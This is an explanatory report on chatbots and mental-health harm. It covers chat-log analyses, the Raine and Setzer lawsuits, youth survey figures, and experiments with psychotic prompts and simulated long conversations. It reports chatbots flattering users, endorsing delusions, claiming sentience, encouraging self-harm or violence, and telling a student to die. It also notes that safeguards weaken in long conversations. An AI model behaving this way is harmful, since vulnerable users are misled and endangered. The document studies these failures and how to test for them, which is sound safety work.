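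The symptom explanation is plausible. A person who cannot sleep and suspects a hidden meaning in everything has good reason to consult a chatbot, which answers at any hour. Sheffield's remark about a hunger for answers also supports this explanation, since that hunger would lead people in early psychosis to use chatbots more. Some overlap between psychosis and chatbot use is also inevitable. University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis* cites a RAND survey in which 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21, an age when psychosis often begins, used generative AI for mental health advice.

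Doctors disagree about whether chatbots trigger psychosis. Joseph Pierre, who led the report on the bereaved woman, argues that her case shows psychosis can arise during chatbot use in people with no history of it. Sarma, his co-author, told UCSF Magazine that a chatbot was unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, though he was not certain. The two views are compatible, because a person can be vulnerable for years without an episode. Case reports can't be used to determine how many vulnerable people would have stayed well without the chatbot. Paul Appelbaum, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, says in Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that it may be hard to tell in an individual case whether a chatbot triggered an episode or amplified one that was emerging.

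Amplification has the most support. It was the most common role at Vanderbilt, and the case reports include replies that plainly endorsed a delusion. However, *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, concludes that the existing evidence cannot establish even that chatbots make psychosis worse. The review is right that this is unproven, since no study has shown what would have happened to the same patients without a chatbot. But weeks of agreement from a fluent, always-available chatbot would probably affect someone whose beliefs were still forming.

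Chatbots could also do harm without endorsing what users say. Torous says in the same interview that people in these cases often stay up all night and withdraw from others, which is bad for anyone's mental health. If lost sleep causes much of the harm, a less sycophantic chatbot would still be dangerous to someone who talked to it all night, and a sycophancy evaluation would not detect the problem.

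### Studies that could separate the explanations

UCSF and Stanford University have begun inviting psychiatric patients to share their chat logs, which researchers will compare with their medical records. Dated messages could show whether a delusion appeared before the chatbot first encouraged it, and whether heavy use began before or after the first symptoms. The study can therefore test, in a way that clinical notes cannot, whether heavy use is a symptom of illness rather than a cause. Because the study includes only patients, it cannot show whether chatbots increase the number of people who become ill.

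For that, researchers would need to recruit people while they were still well, record their chatbot use and follow them. About 1 person in 4,000 in the general population develops a psychotic disorder each year, so detecting an increase of a third would require roughly 670,000 heavy users and as many people who used chatbots little or not at all. The study could be much smaller if it recruited from clinics for people at high risk of psychosis. If, hypothetically, 15% of their patients normally became psychotic during the study and heavy chatbot use raised this to 20%, about 920 people in each group would be enough.

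Following people over time would establish the order of events, but those who chose to use chatbots heavily might still have been lonelier or closer to illness from the start. Random assignment removes this problem. Giving people at risk a chatbot known to flatter them would be unethical, but researchers could randomly offer some of them a version designed to challenge delusions and avoid late-night sessions, while the rest kept their usual chatbot. Østergaard has also called for controlled experiments on how a chatbot's behaviour affects symptoms.

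OpenAI abruptly changed its default model in August 2025 while its user numbers kept rising, which makes it easier to separate the effect of sycophancy from that of growing use. If sycophancy had been driving the cases, the number per user should have fallen in the following months. Vanderbilt saw fewer than one case a month, but 20 hospitals of its size would see about 14 a month, enough to detect a large fall within a year. Clinicians would have to ask every patient about chatbot use throughout that period, or growing awareness among staff could hide the change.

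## Chat logs and court records of reported harm

Hospital records rarely include what the chatbot wrote, but many users still have the whole conversation. In March 2026, a team led by Stanford University researchers published *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people. By their own account or their family's, all 19 had come to psychological harm while using a chatbot. Lawsuits have made parts of other conversations public, including those of two teenagers who died by suicide.

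### The 19 users

From September 2025 to January 2026, the researchers ran an online survey in which people who felt a chatbot had harmed them could upload their logs. More logs came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for such people, and journalists referred some users whose stories they had investigated. The researchers left out eight logs in other languages, files that were hard to process, and logs with no sign of delusions. Because of this selection, all 19 remaining users showed signs of delusion. Only four gave their age or sex, and they were between 30 and 55, so the study provides little evidence about minors.

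Some of these people used chatbots far more than most people do. The heaviest user and the chatbot exchanged 121,415 messages in 583 days. If the user wrote half of those, they sent roughly 100 a day, while the average ChatGPT user sent about 25 a week in mid-2025. The longest conversation ran to 5,067 messages, but the median was 14, so a developer who randomly sampled even these users' conversations would mostly have read short ones.

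Many of the logs began with ordinary requests. One user wanted career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another was writing a screenplay and fell in love with one of its characters, played by the chatbot. A third discussed physics, received a mistaken explanation, and came to believe there was a way to see the future. The chatbot praised this user's decision to notify space agencies.

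About half of the users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and about half had long discussions about whether the chatbot was sentient. One user showed the chatbot articles and friends' opinions that contradicted its claims. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something others had worked to suppress. In such a case, even good counterevidence from a relative may not help, because the chatbot may explain it away too.

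### How the researchers labelled the messages

The researchers wrote 28 codes, or labels for what a message contains, after reading the logs and discussing them with a psychiatrist on the team. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to score how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, given the three messages before it. Most codes counted as present at a score of 7 or higher, but codes about self-harm or violence required at least a 9. Two users had supplied nearly half of all the messages, so the researchers calculated a rate for each person and averaged those rates.

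To check the model's labels, team members read samples without knowing how the model had labeled them. The last column of the table gives the number of labels that most human readers agreed with.

| Content of the message | Average share of messages | Labels that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| User expresses a delusion | 15.5% of user messages | 8 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims feelings or sentience | 21.2% of chatbot messages | 13 of 14 |
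| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% of chatbot messages | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot gives the user or the chat grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65% of chatbot messages | 15 of 18 |

The model applied codes too often. In 280 checks on randomly chosen messages, it found a match 49 times, while the majority of human reviewers found one 25 times. The figure for claims of sentience is fairly reliable, since people confirmed nearly all of the labels they checked, but the figure for grand significance could be far too high.

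Moore and colleagues also report that more than 80% of chatbot messages contained at least one marker of sycophancy, although a chart in the same paper shows more than 70%. But the markers include praising the user and restating what the user has just said, which good teachers also do routinely. Without logs from people who stayed well, nobody can tell whether these users received more sycophancy than others. The chatbots' claims of sentience are harder to explain as politeness, and 18 of the 19 users received them repeatedly.

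Of the messages for which the logs recorded the model, 81% came from conversations with GPT-4o and 12% from conversations with GPT-5. The researchers had too little data to compare the two models, but they found sycophancy and delusional content in the GPT-5 conversations too.

### Declarations of affection

Fifteen of the 19 users repeatedly expressed romantic interest in the chatbot. After a user did so, the researchers estimated, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Some users invented rituals and coded messages to preserve "their" chatbot from one session to the next, and feared that its developer would erase it.

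After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative point. This doesn't show that affection kept people talking, because the result would be the same if romantic messages were more common in long conversations for some other reason. A message halfway through a conversation of 400 messages has 200 after it, while one halfway through a conversation of 40 has 20. Probably affection lengthens conversations and long conversations also lead to affection.

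The correlation is a warning for developers in either case. If an A/B test favors versions that users come back to, as OpenAI's did in April 2025, a chatbot that reciprocates users' declarations of love could win because the most attached users keep returning.

### Replies to suicidal and violent thoughts

Two of the researchers read every message that the model had labelled as suicidal or violent. They confirmed that users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 of 81 messages, and thoughts of violence against others in 82 of 133. Only three users sent more than four suicidal messages each, and only two sent more than four violent ones. One of the 19 users died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

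Within three messages of a suicidal message, the chatbot acknowledged the person's feelings in 66.2% of cases. It discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven cases. The last figure is weak because people who checked ten of the model's labels for assisting self-harm agreed with only three. At that rate, about two of the seven cases would be real.

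There is better evidence that the chatbot often failed to steer people towards safety. In more than four cases out of ten, the labelling model detected no discouragement and no suggestion of help. Human reviewers confirmed only seven of the ten discouragement labels they checked, so the true share of cases without discouragement may be higher. However, some of the 69 messages came close together, and a good counsellor would not repeat a helpline number after every sentence.

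The chatbot's replies to violent thoughts look worse, but the numbers are less certain. The paper says in one place that the chatbot encouraged violence in a third of cases, and in another that it did so in 17%. The lower number may be a mistake, because 17% is also the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence. Again, people agreed with only three of the ten labels they checked. In one case, a user who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend wrote that he would kill people there. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and then, if he still wanted revenge, "do it with her beside you".

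### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) presents only the parents' side, and Jay Edelson and the other lawyers who wrote it chose which messages to quote.

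The parents allege that ChatGPT became their son's closest confidant, gave him information about methods of suicide, and advised him not to open up to his mother. According to the complaint, OpenAI's own software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. By March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, and its memory feature had recorded his age. Yet the parents say OpenAI never stopped a conversation, even though ChatGPT routinely refuses requests for copyrighted text.

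They blame the chatbot's design and OpenAI's rush to release it. The complaint cites reports that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week so that it could launch GPT-4o a day before a Google event in May 2024. Edelson told Fortune (2025) that the trial would be about whether the company had rushed out a dangerous product to win the AI race.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its court answer that November, it argued that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown significant risk factors for several years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted selected parts of chats that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under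 seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

Much of what the two sides say is compatible. A chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still give dangerous replies in between, and the plaintiffs accept in their complaint that ChatGPT sometimes mentioned crisis services. They also quote Adam as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. The sides disagree about what would have happened if the chatbot had behaved differently, which nobody can determine from a transcript. A user's earlier illness does not show that the product was safe, since a chatbot may be dangerous only to people who are already unwell.

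Adam died two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic update that it withdrew, so the update could not have contributed to his death. He used earlier versions of GPT-4o, perhaps including the late-March version that OpenAI later restored.

If the alleged scores are right, OpenAI had also measured the danger and not acted on it, and a larger test before release would not have fixed that. Counting flags per person could have helped. Suppose such a system wrongly flags one message in 1,000. Someone who exchanges 650 messages a day, the peak the parents allege, would get four or five false flags a week. Chance alone would produce 20 or more in fewer than one week in a million. A novelist writing about suicide could still reach that number, so a person would have to review the case, but the reviewer would have far more evidence than a single flagged sentence.

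### Why tests of single replies miss failures in long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a statement admitting that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It said, for example, that ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but after many messages over a long period might give an answer that breaks its own rules. The admission is credible because a company has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness while families are suing it. However, OpenAI did not say how long a conversation must be before the safeguards weaken, or how much they weaken.

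An example with invented rates shows how a test of single replies could miss the problem. Suppose a model gives suicidal users a dangerous reply once in every 100,000 replies during the first 500 replies of a conversation, and once in every 1,000 after that. A test of 10,000 opening messages from such users has about a 10% chance of producing at least one dangerous reply. A suicidal user who receives 1,000 replies in one conversation has about a 40% chance of getting at least one. Testing more opening messages would not reveal the later rate.

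Some replies seem harmless unless you know what came earlier in the conversation. Helping someone write an affectionate letter to his parents is usually kind, but not if he has spent weeks telling the chatbot that he wants to die. A grader who sees only the last message and the reply would approve the help in both cases. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) points out that the warning signs may be in a separate conversation. In August 2025 the company was still researching how to make the model respond properly to someone who expressed suicidal intent in one chat and then opened another.

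Automated monitoring after release can also miss serious cases. OpenAI acknowledged that its systems had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because the software underestimated how serious it was. The Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI's software gave the last photograph Adam sent a self-harm score of 0%, even though it followed months of messages about suicide.

A developer can test long conversations, but each one takes hundreds of replies and needs a person or another model to play the user convincingly throughout. Testing single replies is easier, but an evaluator who drew one of the 100 referrals that OpenAI cites in its defence would have given ChatGPT full marks.

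### The Sewell Setzer case

Fortune noted that the Raine case was not the first of its kind. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October.

Garcia alleged that the chatbots had drawn her son into an emotional and sexual relationship, and that the chatbot had not responded properly when he wrote about suicide. She also alleged that Character.AI had made the product addictive and offered it to children without adequate protection. The company expressed condolences and announced new safety features. In court, it argued that the constitutional right to free speech protects what its chatbots write. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed and declined, at that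 stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Garcia's case therefore ended without a trial or any finding about what the company knew or whether the chatbot contributed to the death. Character.AI had already announced that it would end open-ended role-play for users under 18.

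Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Futurism. In the United States, bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, and people with claims must wait with its other creditors. Any family that had not settled by then may find it harder to get compensation or to make the company's internal records public.

Role-play complicates testing because a chatbot playing a character is supposed to stay in character, and much of what it writes would be alarming in any other context. An evaluator therefore has to decide when a user has stopped treating the exchange as fiction, but a 14-year-old in love with a character may type the same words as one who is enjoying a story.

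### Lawsuits in 2026

The Raine suit is now part of a larger proceeding. A document from the Superior Court of California (2026) lists it with cases from San Francisco, San Diego, Alameda and Los Angeles counties. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until the court assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). His order did not address whether the allegations were true.

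In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI said that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more cases, and asked the public to reserve judgement because first filings often leave out important circumstances. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four suits on 14 October, after a dozen earlier ones, and that the new suits are expected to join the coordinated proceeding. One of the four concerns the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

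A federal court is hearing a case about an adult, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate alleges that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. Daily Journal (2026) reports that in April, in another procedural ruling, a judge refused to halt this suit while a state court deals with the mother's death.

Moore and colleagues note that in December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand protection against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued it on 14 October.

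They mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They also accuse the company of encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and promoting or failing to discourage suicide and violence. They allege that it tested new models too little and used sycophancy to make people dependent. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

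The states' main claim concerns what OpenAI told its customers, so they may be able to win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. Bernard and Hendrix found that the states behind the eight new suits share lawyers and that the complaints contain long identical passages, so their agreement does not show that eight investigations independently reached the same conclusion.

A trial could still make public evidence that OpenAI holds and researchers have been unable to get, including the full conversations, its software's scores and its internal discussions of safety. But courts move slowly, which limits how useful this evidence will be. Adam Raine used versions of a model that OpenAI replaced as the default in August 2025, so even an early verdict would concern a product that most users no longer have.

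### How many minors use chatbots for support

Lawsuits concern minors who came to harm, and to estimate a risk one also needs to know how many others used chatbots in the same way. Moore and colleagues cite three US surveys:

| Survey | What young people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| RAND researchers and colleagues, 2025 | Using generative AI for mental health advice | 13% |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | Regularly using AI for companionship | 52% |
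| Center for Democracy and Technology, 2025 | Having had an AI companion in the past year, or knowing someone who had | 42% |

These figures differ mainly because they come from different questions. The last one also counts acquaintances, so several friends could answer yes because of the same student with an AI companion. The first covers people aged 12 to 21, and the share was 22% among those aged 18 to 21. If every year of age had equal weight in the sample, the share among 12- to 17-year-olds would be about 7%, or nearly two million people in the United States.

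Minors who use chatbots for companionship are therefore not rare users, and a test that leaves them out omits a large part of the public. The developer needs permission and care to include them, but not an enormous sample. A minor in a suicidal crisis is much rarer, and one who is also months into a conversation is rarer still.

Chatbots have so many users that some will die by suicide whatever chatbots do. About 2,000 Americans aged 14 to 18 die by suicide each year. If 52% of them regularly used AI for companionship, the share in the Common Sense Media survey, there would be about 1,000 deaths a year among regular users even if chatbots harmed nobody. If regular use raised the risk by 10%, it would cause about 100 more deaths a year, and normal yearly variation could hide the increase. The number of lawsuits is far below either figure, so it is almost no evidence of whether the risk has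 risen.

### What cases chosen for their outcome can show

Hill and Valentino-DeVries described nearly 50 people in crisis for the New York Times, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. They do not explain how they found these people, and the group is almost certainly not representative. Reporters hear about a case when someone survives to tell it or a family discovers the chat logs, and when somebody is willing to talk to a newspaper.

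The count is therefore probably far below the true number of crises during chatbot use, though it may include people who would have fallen ill anyway. The proportions are also unreliable. A death is more likely to make the news than a brief crisis that ends in recovery, so three deaths among about 50 cases do not mean that 6% of such crises are fatal.

Adding the newspaper's cases to the lawsuits and the Stanford logs could count some people twice. Journalists referred some participants to Moore and colleagues, and Adam Raine appears in both the newspaper's reporting and the court records. A few dozen people may account for much of what the public knows about these failures.

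One authentic log is enough to prove that a model can endorse a delusion or discourage a child from confiding in his mother. Because the log records the order of events, readers can also see whether the user or the chatbot introduced an idea, and whether a safeguard appeared once and then stopped working. Engineers can turn that sequence into a test without knowing how often the failure happens.

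Such cases can't establish how common harm is, because the people who collected them were looking for it. They also can't show what would have happened if the person had talked to a more careful chatbot or to nobody. The nearest substitute would be to compare them with logs from people who used the same model just as heavily and had similar troubles but stayed well. If the chatbot also claimed sentience in 21% of its messages to those people, such claims would look much less dangerous. Companies already hold those logs. Moore and colleagues ask them to share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers, and to include borderline cases in which nothing bad happened.

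### A hostile reply to a student

In November 2024 Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using Google's Gemini chatbot for coursework on problems facing older people. After a series of ordinary questions, Gemini called him a burden on society and told him to die. The conversation, which he shared publicly, contained no obvious attempt to provoke the model. Google told CBS News that language models sometimes give nonsensical responses, that this response had broken its policies, and that it had acted to prevent similar ones.

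The output was rare in this case, but nothing known about Reddy or his questions would have led a tester to single him out. If Gemini gave such a reply once in 100 million times, a test of 100,000 prompts would have had a 0.1% chance of finding one. The real rate is unknown because Google did not publish one, and other people who received such replies may not have reported them. Because the conversation was shared, Google could have run a better test by sending the same messages to the same version of the model many thousands of times and counting the hostile replies. This would have measured the elicitation probability for that conversation, but not for all the others.

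The reply was also easy to recognise as a failure. Reddy was shocked and complained. He told CBS News that the message could have pushed someone in a worse state over the edge. If 0.15% of Gemini's weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, and such replies reached users at random, about one reply in 670 would go to someone showing those signs.

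## Experiments with volunteers, test prompts and simulated users

Unlike a study of past chat logs, an experiment lets researchers change the chatbot while keeping the user's messages the same, or randomly assign people to different chatbots. Researchers also choose who takes part, and that choice largely determines which rare failures they can find.

### A 28-day trial with 981 adults

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran alongside their study of heavy voice users. The researchers asked adults to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic, which made nine groups of about 109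 people. Participants regularly answered questionnaires on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that disrupts a person's life.

The assigned conditions made little difference. After adjustment for time spent with the chatbot, people with the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower than text users on a five-point scale of emotional dependence. People given personal topics scored 0.03 points higher on a four-point loneliness scale than people who chose their own. The first gap is not purely a result of random assignment, because users of the engaging voice spent about six minutes a day with the chatbot and text users about four. Adjusting for time therefore compares typical voice users with unusually keen text users, and the two groups may differ in other ways.

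People who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less in contact with others. However, the researchers had not assigned anyone to heavy use. They adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, so the result does not simply mean that lonely people use chatbots more, but a break-up in the second week could still make someone both lonelier and more likely to use the chatbot. The association was modest. A person whose daily use was one standard deviation above average scored about 0.10 points higher on the dependence scale. To test whether heavy use does harm, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different amounts of use, ideally with a group that used no chatbot, which this trial lacked.

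The trial was far too small to study psychosis. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, 981 participants would include 0.7 such people on average, with a 50% chance of including none. Over four weeks, the expected number could reach 2.7 if different people showed signs each week. A trial would need about 4,300 participants to have a 95% chance of including at least one such person in a given week.

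That person would also have been hidden in the averages. If one participant moved from the bottom of the dependence scale to the top, the average for all 981 would rise by 0.004 points. None of the four main questionnaires measured delusions.

The rules for taking part made such a person even less likely to be included. Fang and colleagues recruited only adults in the United States who were fluent in English, so the trial had no minors. The published criteria did not bar people with a mental illness, but they did exclude anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row, did not complete a weekly survey within 72 hours of it being sent, or averaged fewer than ten messages per session. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study. Someone who became manic or went into hospital would probably have been among the 1,558 who did not.

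Participants also used the chatbot very little, averaging 5.3 minutes a day when five were required. The heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. Adam Raine's parents allege that by March 2025 he was spending 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, about eight times the heaviest participant's average. The researchers monitored the trial for extreme use and saw none. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of similar people might still use a chatbot that heavily, which would be 2.4 million people out of 800 million.

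### Prompts with psychotic content

Recruiting people in the middle of a psychotic episode would be difficult and perhaps unethical, but researchers can write the kind of message such a person might send. Elaine Shen and colleagues at Columbia University did this for *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, which *JAMA Psychiatry* published in March 2026.

Shen and colleagues wrote 79 first-person statements based on a standard interview for psychosis risk, with 15 to 17 for each of five symptoms: delusional ideas, suspicion, grandiosity, hallucinations and disorganised speech. They paired each statement with a control prompt of similar length, structure and content but no psychotic element. On 28 and 29 August 2025, they sent every prompt once to three versions of ChatGPT: GPT-5 Auto, then the default for paying users; GPT-4o, the previous paid default;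 and the free version available without an account. Two clinicians, who did not know which version had written each reply, rated all 474 replies as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate. When the clinicians' ratings differed by one step, the researchers used the more favourable one.

NEI's *Chatbots Reinforce Users’ Psychotic Ideations*, a summary for clinicians, reports that most replies to the control prompts were completely appropriate. This matters because a chatbot that sent every user to a helpline would have done well on the psychotic prompts but badly on the controls. Craig (2026), in *Your Chatbot Is a Terrible Therapist. Here’s Why*, reports that chatbots responded appropriately to delusional prompts about half the time in the team's experiments, which have also covered Google's Gemini. When a prompt came from a woman convinced that a clone had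 replaced her husband, ChatGPT offered to help her "spot the clues". It told someone appointed by a "cosmic council" to start by setting up a council of Earth ambassadors.

The published results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of a worse rating for psychotic prompts with the odds for control prompts.

| Version of ChatGPT | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 43 | 18 to 113 |
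| GPT-4o | 14 | 6 to 37 |
| GPT-5 Auto | 9 | 4 to 21 |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so an odds ratio of 43 does not mean that a poor reply was 43 times as likely. If half of the psychotic prompts got a poor reply from the free version, their odds would be 1. The odds for the control prompts would then be 1/43, a rate of 2.3%, and poor replies would be about 22 times as common for the psychotic prompts. *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (Dolan, 2026) gives a different figure for the free version because that figure comes from a joint analysis of all three versions. In that analysis, the ratio for GPT-5 Auto was about 8.5.

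The joint analysis gives good evidence that the free version was worse than GPT-5 Auto (p = 0.005). Amandeep Jutla, who oversaw the experiments, told Dolan that OpenAI had reported 900 million users and only 50 million subscribers. People at risk of psychosis also tend to be poorer than average, so they may be less likely to pay for a subscription.

Jutla added that the team saw no difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5. The two could still have differed, because with 79 psychotic prompts per version and failure rates near one half, the test was likely to detect only a gap of about 20 percentage points or more.

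OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had also released at least two newer versions of ChatGPT by the time the study came out. Later experiments tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which also have successors.

These failures were common in tests that included the right kind of user. With a 50% failure rate, five prompts would have a 97% chance of producing at least one failure. Such people are a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, but a developer can build a test entirely from their messages.

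Sending each prompt once is less useful for finding rare replies than sending it repeatedly. *Beyond Simulations*, which compares a mental health chatbot called Ash with OpenAI's models, sent each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times to each of four models. Even 100 good replies to a question would leave an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate for that question.

### How failures change as a conversation grows

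Jutla told Dolan that the Columbia study may underestimate the problem, because many of the reported cases involved very long conversations. To test long conversations, researchers need a person or a program to play the user. An early attempt, *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), used 16 test cases of 12 turns each. The cases were paired, with one presenting a theme openly and the other only implying a similar theme.

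A team led by researchers at the University of Oxford worked on a larger scale. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes their system, SIM-VAIL, in which a language model plays psychiatric patients. According to *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, the team paired 30 kinds of simulated user with nine chatbots in 810 conversations, three for each pairing. Another model rated the replies for 13 kinds of risk.

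Risk usually built up over several turns. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* reports that risk was highest, and rose most sharply, with simulated mania and psychosis, and was lowest with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The grading may partly explain the low result for obsessive-compulsive disorder, because repeated reassurance can feed an obsession even though each reply looks kind.

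Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, measured the effect of conversation length more directly. One researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious, and Lee thought he could edit reality. The team then gave this history to five other models as if it were their own, and added a new message, such as one about a plan to stop psychiatric medication. Each model answered 12 such messages with no history, with the first 50 turns and with all 116. Human raters scored the replies for risk from 0 to 3.

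GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. A developer who tested only opening messages would have measured a score about a third as high as the one after 116 turns. When asked about consciousness, GPT-4o denied being conscious if there was no history, but called itself "an emergent mind" after 116 turns. The risk score for Google's Gemini 3 Pro also rose significantly. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was already dangerous at the start. When a user with no history said that his reflection was a malevolent being, it told him to drive an iron nail through the mirror while reciting a psalm backwards.

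Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 intervened more as the conversation history grew. They used the long relationship to make a change of course easier to accept, for example by taking responsibility for earlier mistakes. Long conversations therefore do not inevitably weaken a model's safeguards. However, the experiment used only one story, and the danger became more obvious as it went on, so a model good at recognising plain delusions had more evidence of them at turn 116 than at turn 50.

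Real conversations gave a less reassuring result. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of the people in the earlier Stanford study of chat logs to newer models, which had to reply to each of the user's messages in turn. Most stretches had about 20 messages. In a separate test of length, the researchers added earlier messages from the same conversation. With 350 added, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Only long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add, so the increase may partly reflect differences between the conversations tested.

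A further analysis separated the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of bad replies already in its history. For every 100 added messages, delusional replies became about 4 percentage points more common, romantic and similar replies about 6 points more common, and attempts to discourage harm about 4 points less common. GPT-5.4 also produced more delusional replies as the history grew, whereas GPT-5.2 had become safer as the conversation with Lee went on. The change of model may explain this difference, but real logs may also be harder to handle because they switch between ordinary and delusional subjects, while Lee's conversation moved steadily towards a crisis.

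Three other simulations use shorter conversations. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) varies distress and delusion separately so researchers can tell which of the two affects the chatbot's replies. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) gives 15 models the same script of a user sliding into psychosis. *AI Psychosis* (2026) builds its simulated users from real people's Reddit posts. The table compares five of the designs.

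| Study | Source of the user's messages | Length | Users or stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Psychogenic Machine* | Prepared cases | 12 turns | 16 |
| *Lost in Delusion* | Language model | 16 turns | 30 |
| *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* | Fixed script | 30 messages | 1 |
| Nicholls and colleagues | Researcher playing a role | Up to 116 turns | 1 |
| *DelusionEval* | Real logs | About 20 messages, plus 350 in the test of length | 18 |

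The longest conversation in the Stanford logs ran to 5,067 messages, more than ten times the length of anything in the table.

### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

Most direct comparisons between simulated and real users come from customer service, where the right outcome is easy to define. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who carried out 165 tasks with an AI agent. The simulated users were too cooperative, too alike in style, and rarely frustrated or vague, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

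In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) similarly compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on shopping tasks. Tests with simulated users overstated the agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. They also exposed different failures from those real people encountered. The simulated users were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

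In a mental health test, simulated users could make a chatbot look either safer or more dangerous than it is with real people. A cooperative simulated patient may agree to see a doctor after one suggestion, where a real one would argue or open a new chat. A model instructed to stay delusional may continue the conversation long after a real person would have stopped to sleep.

Researchers have tried to check this. Two raters with training in clinical psychology reviewed a sample of the simulated messages for *Lost in Delusion*, and *AI Psychosis* measured how closely each simulated user's language matched the original person's posts. Both checks are sensible, but what people post on a public forum may be very different from what they tell a chatbot in private.

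*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) points out that simulated conversations can each sound genuine while the set as a whole looks nothing like real use. For example, 1,000 convincing conversations might include no 15-year-olds and nobody who talks for more than an hour. The researchers therefore compared simulated users with 1,000 real conversations across 16 areas of chatbot use. A collection of that size would contain hardly any users in crisis, so it could not show whether simulated users in crisis were realistic.

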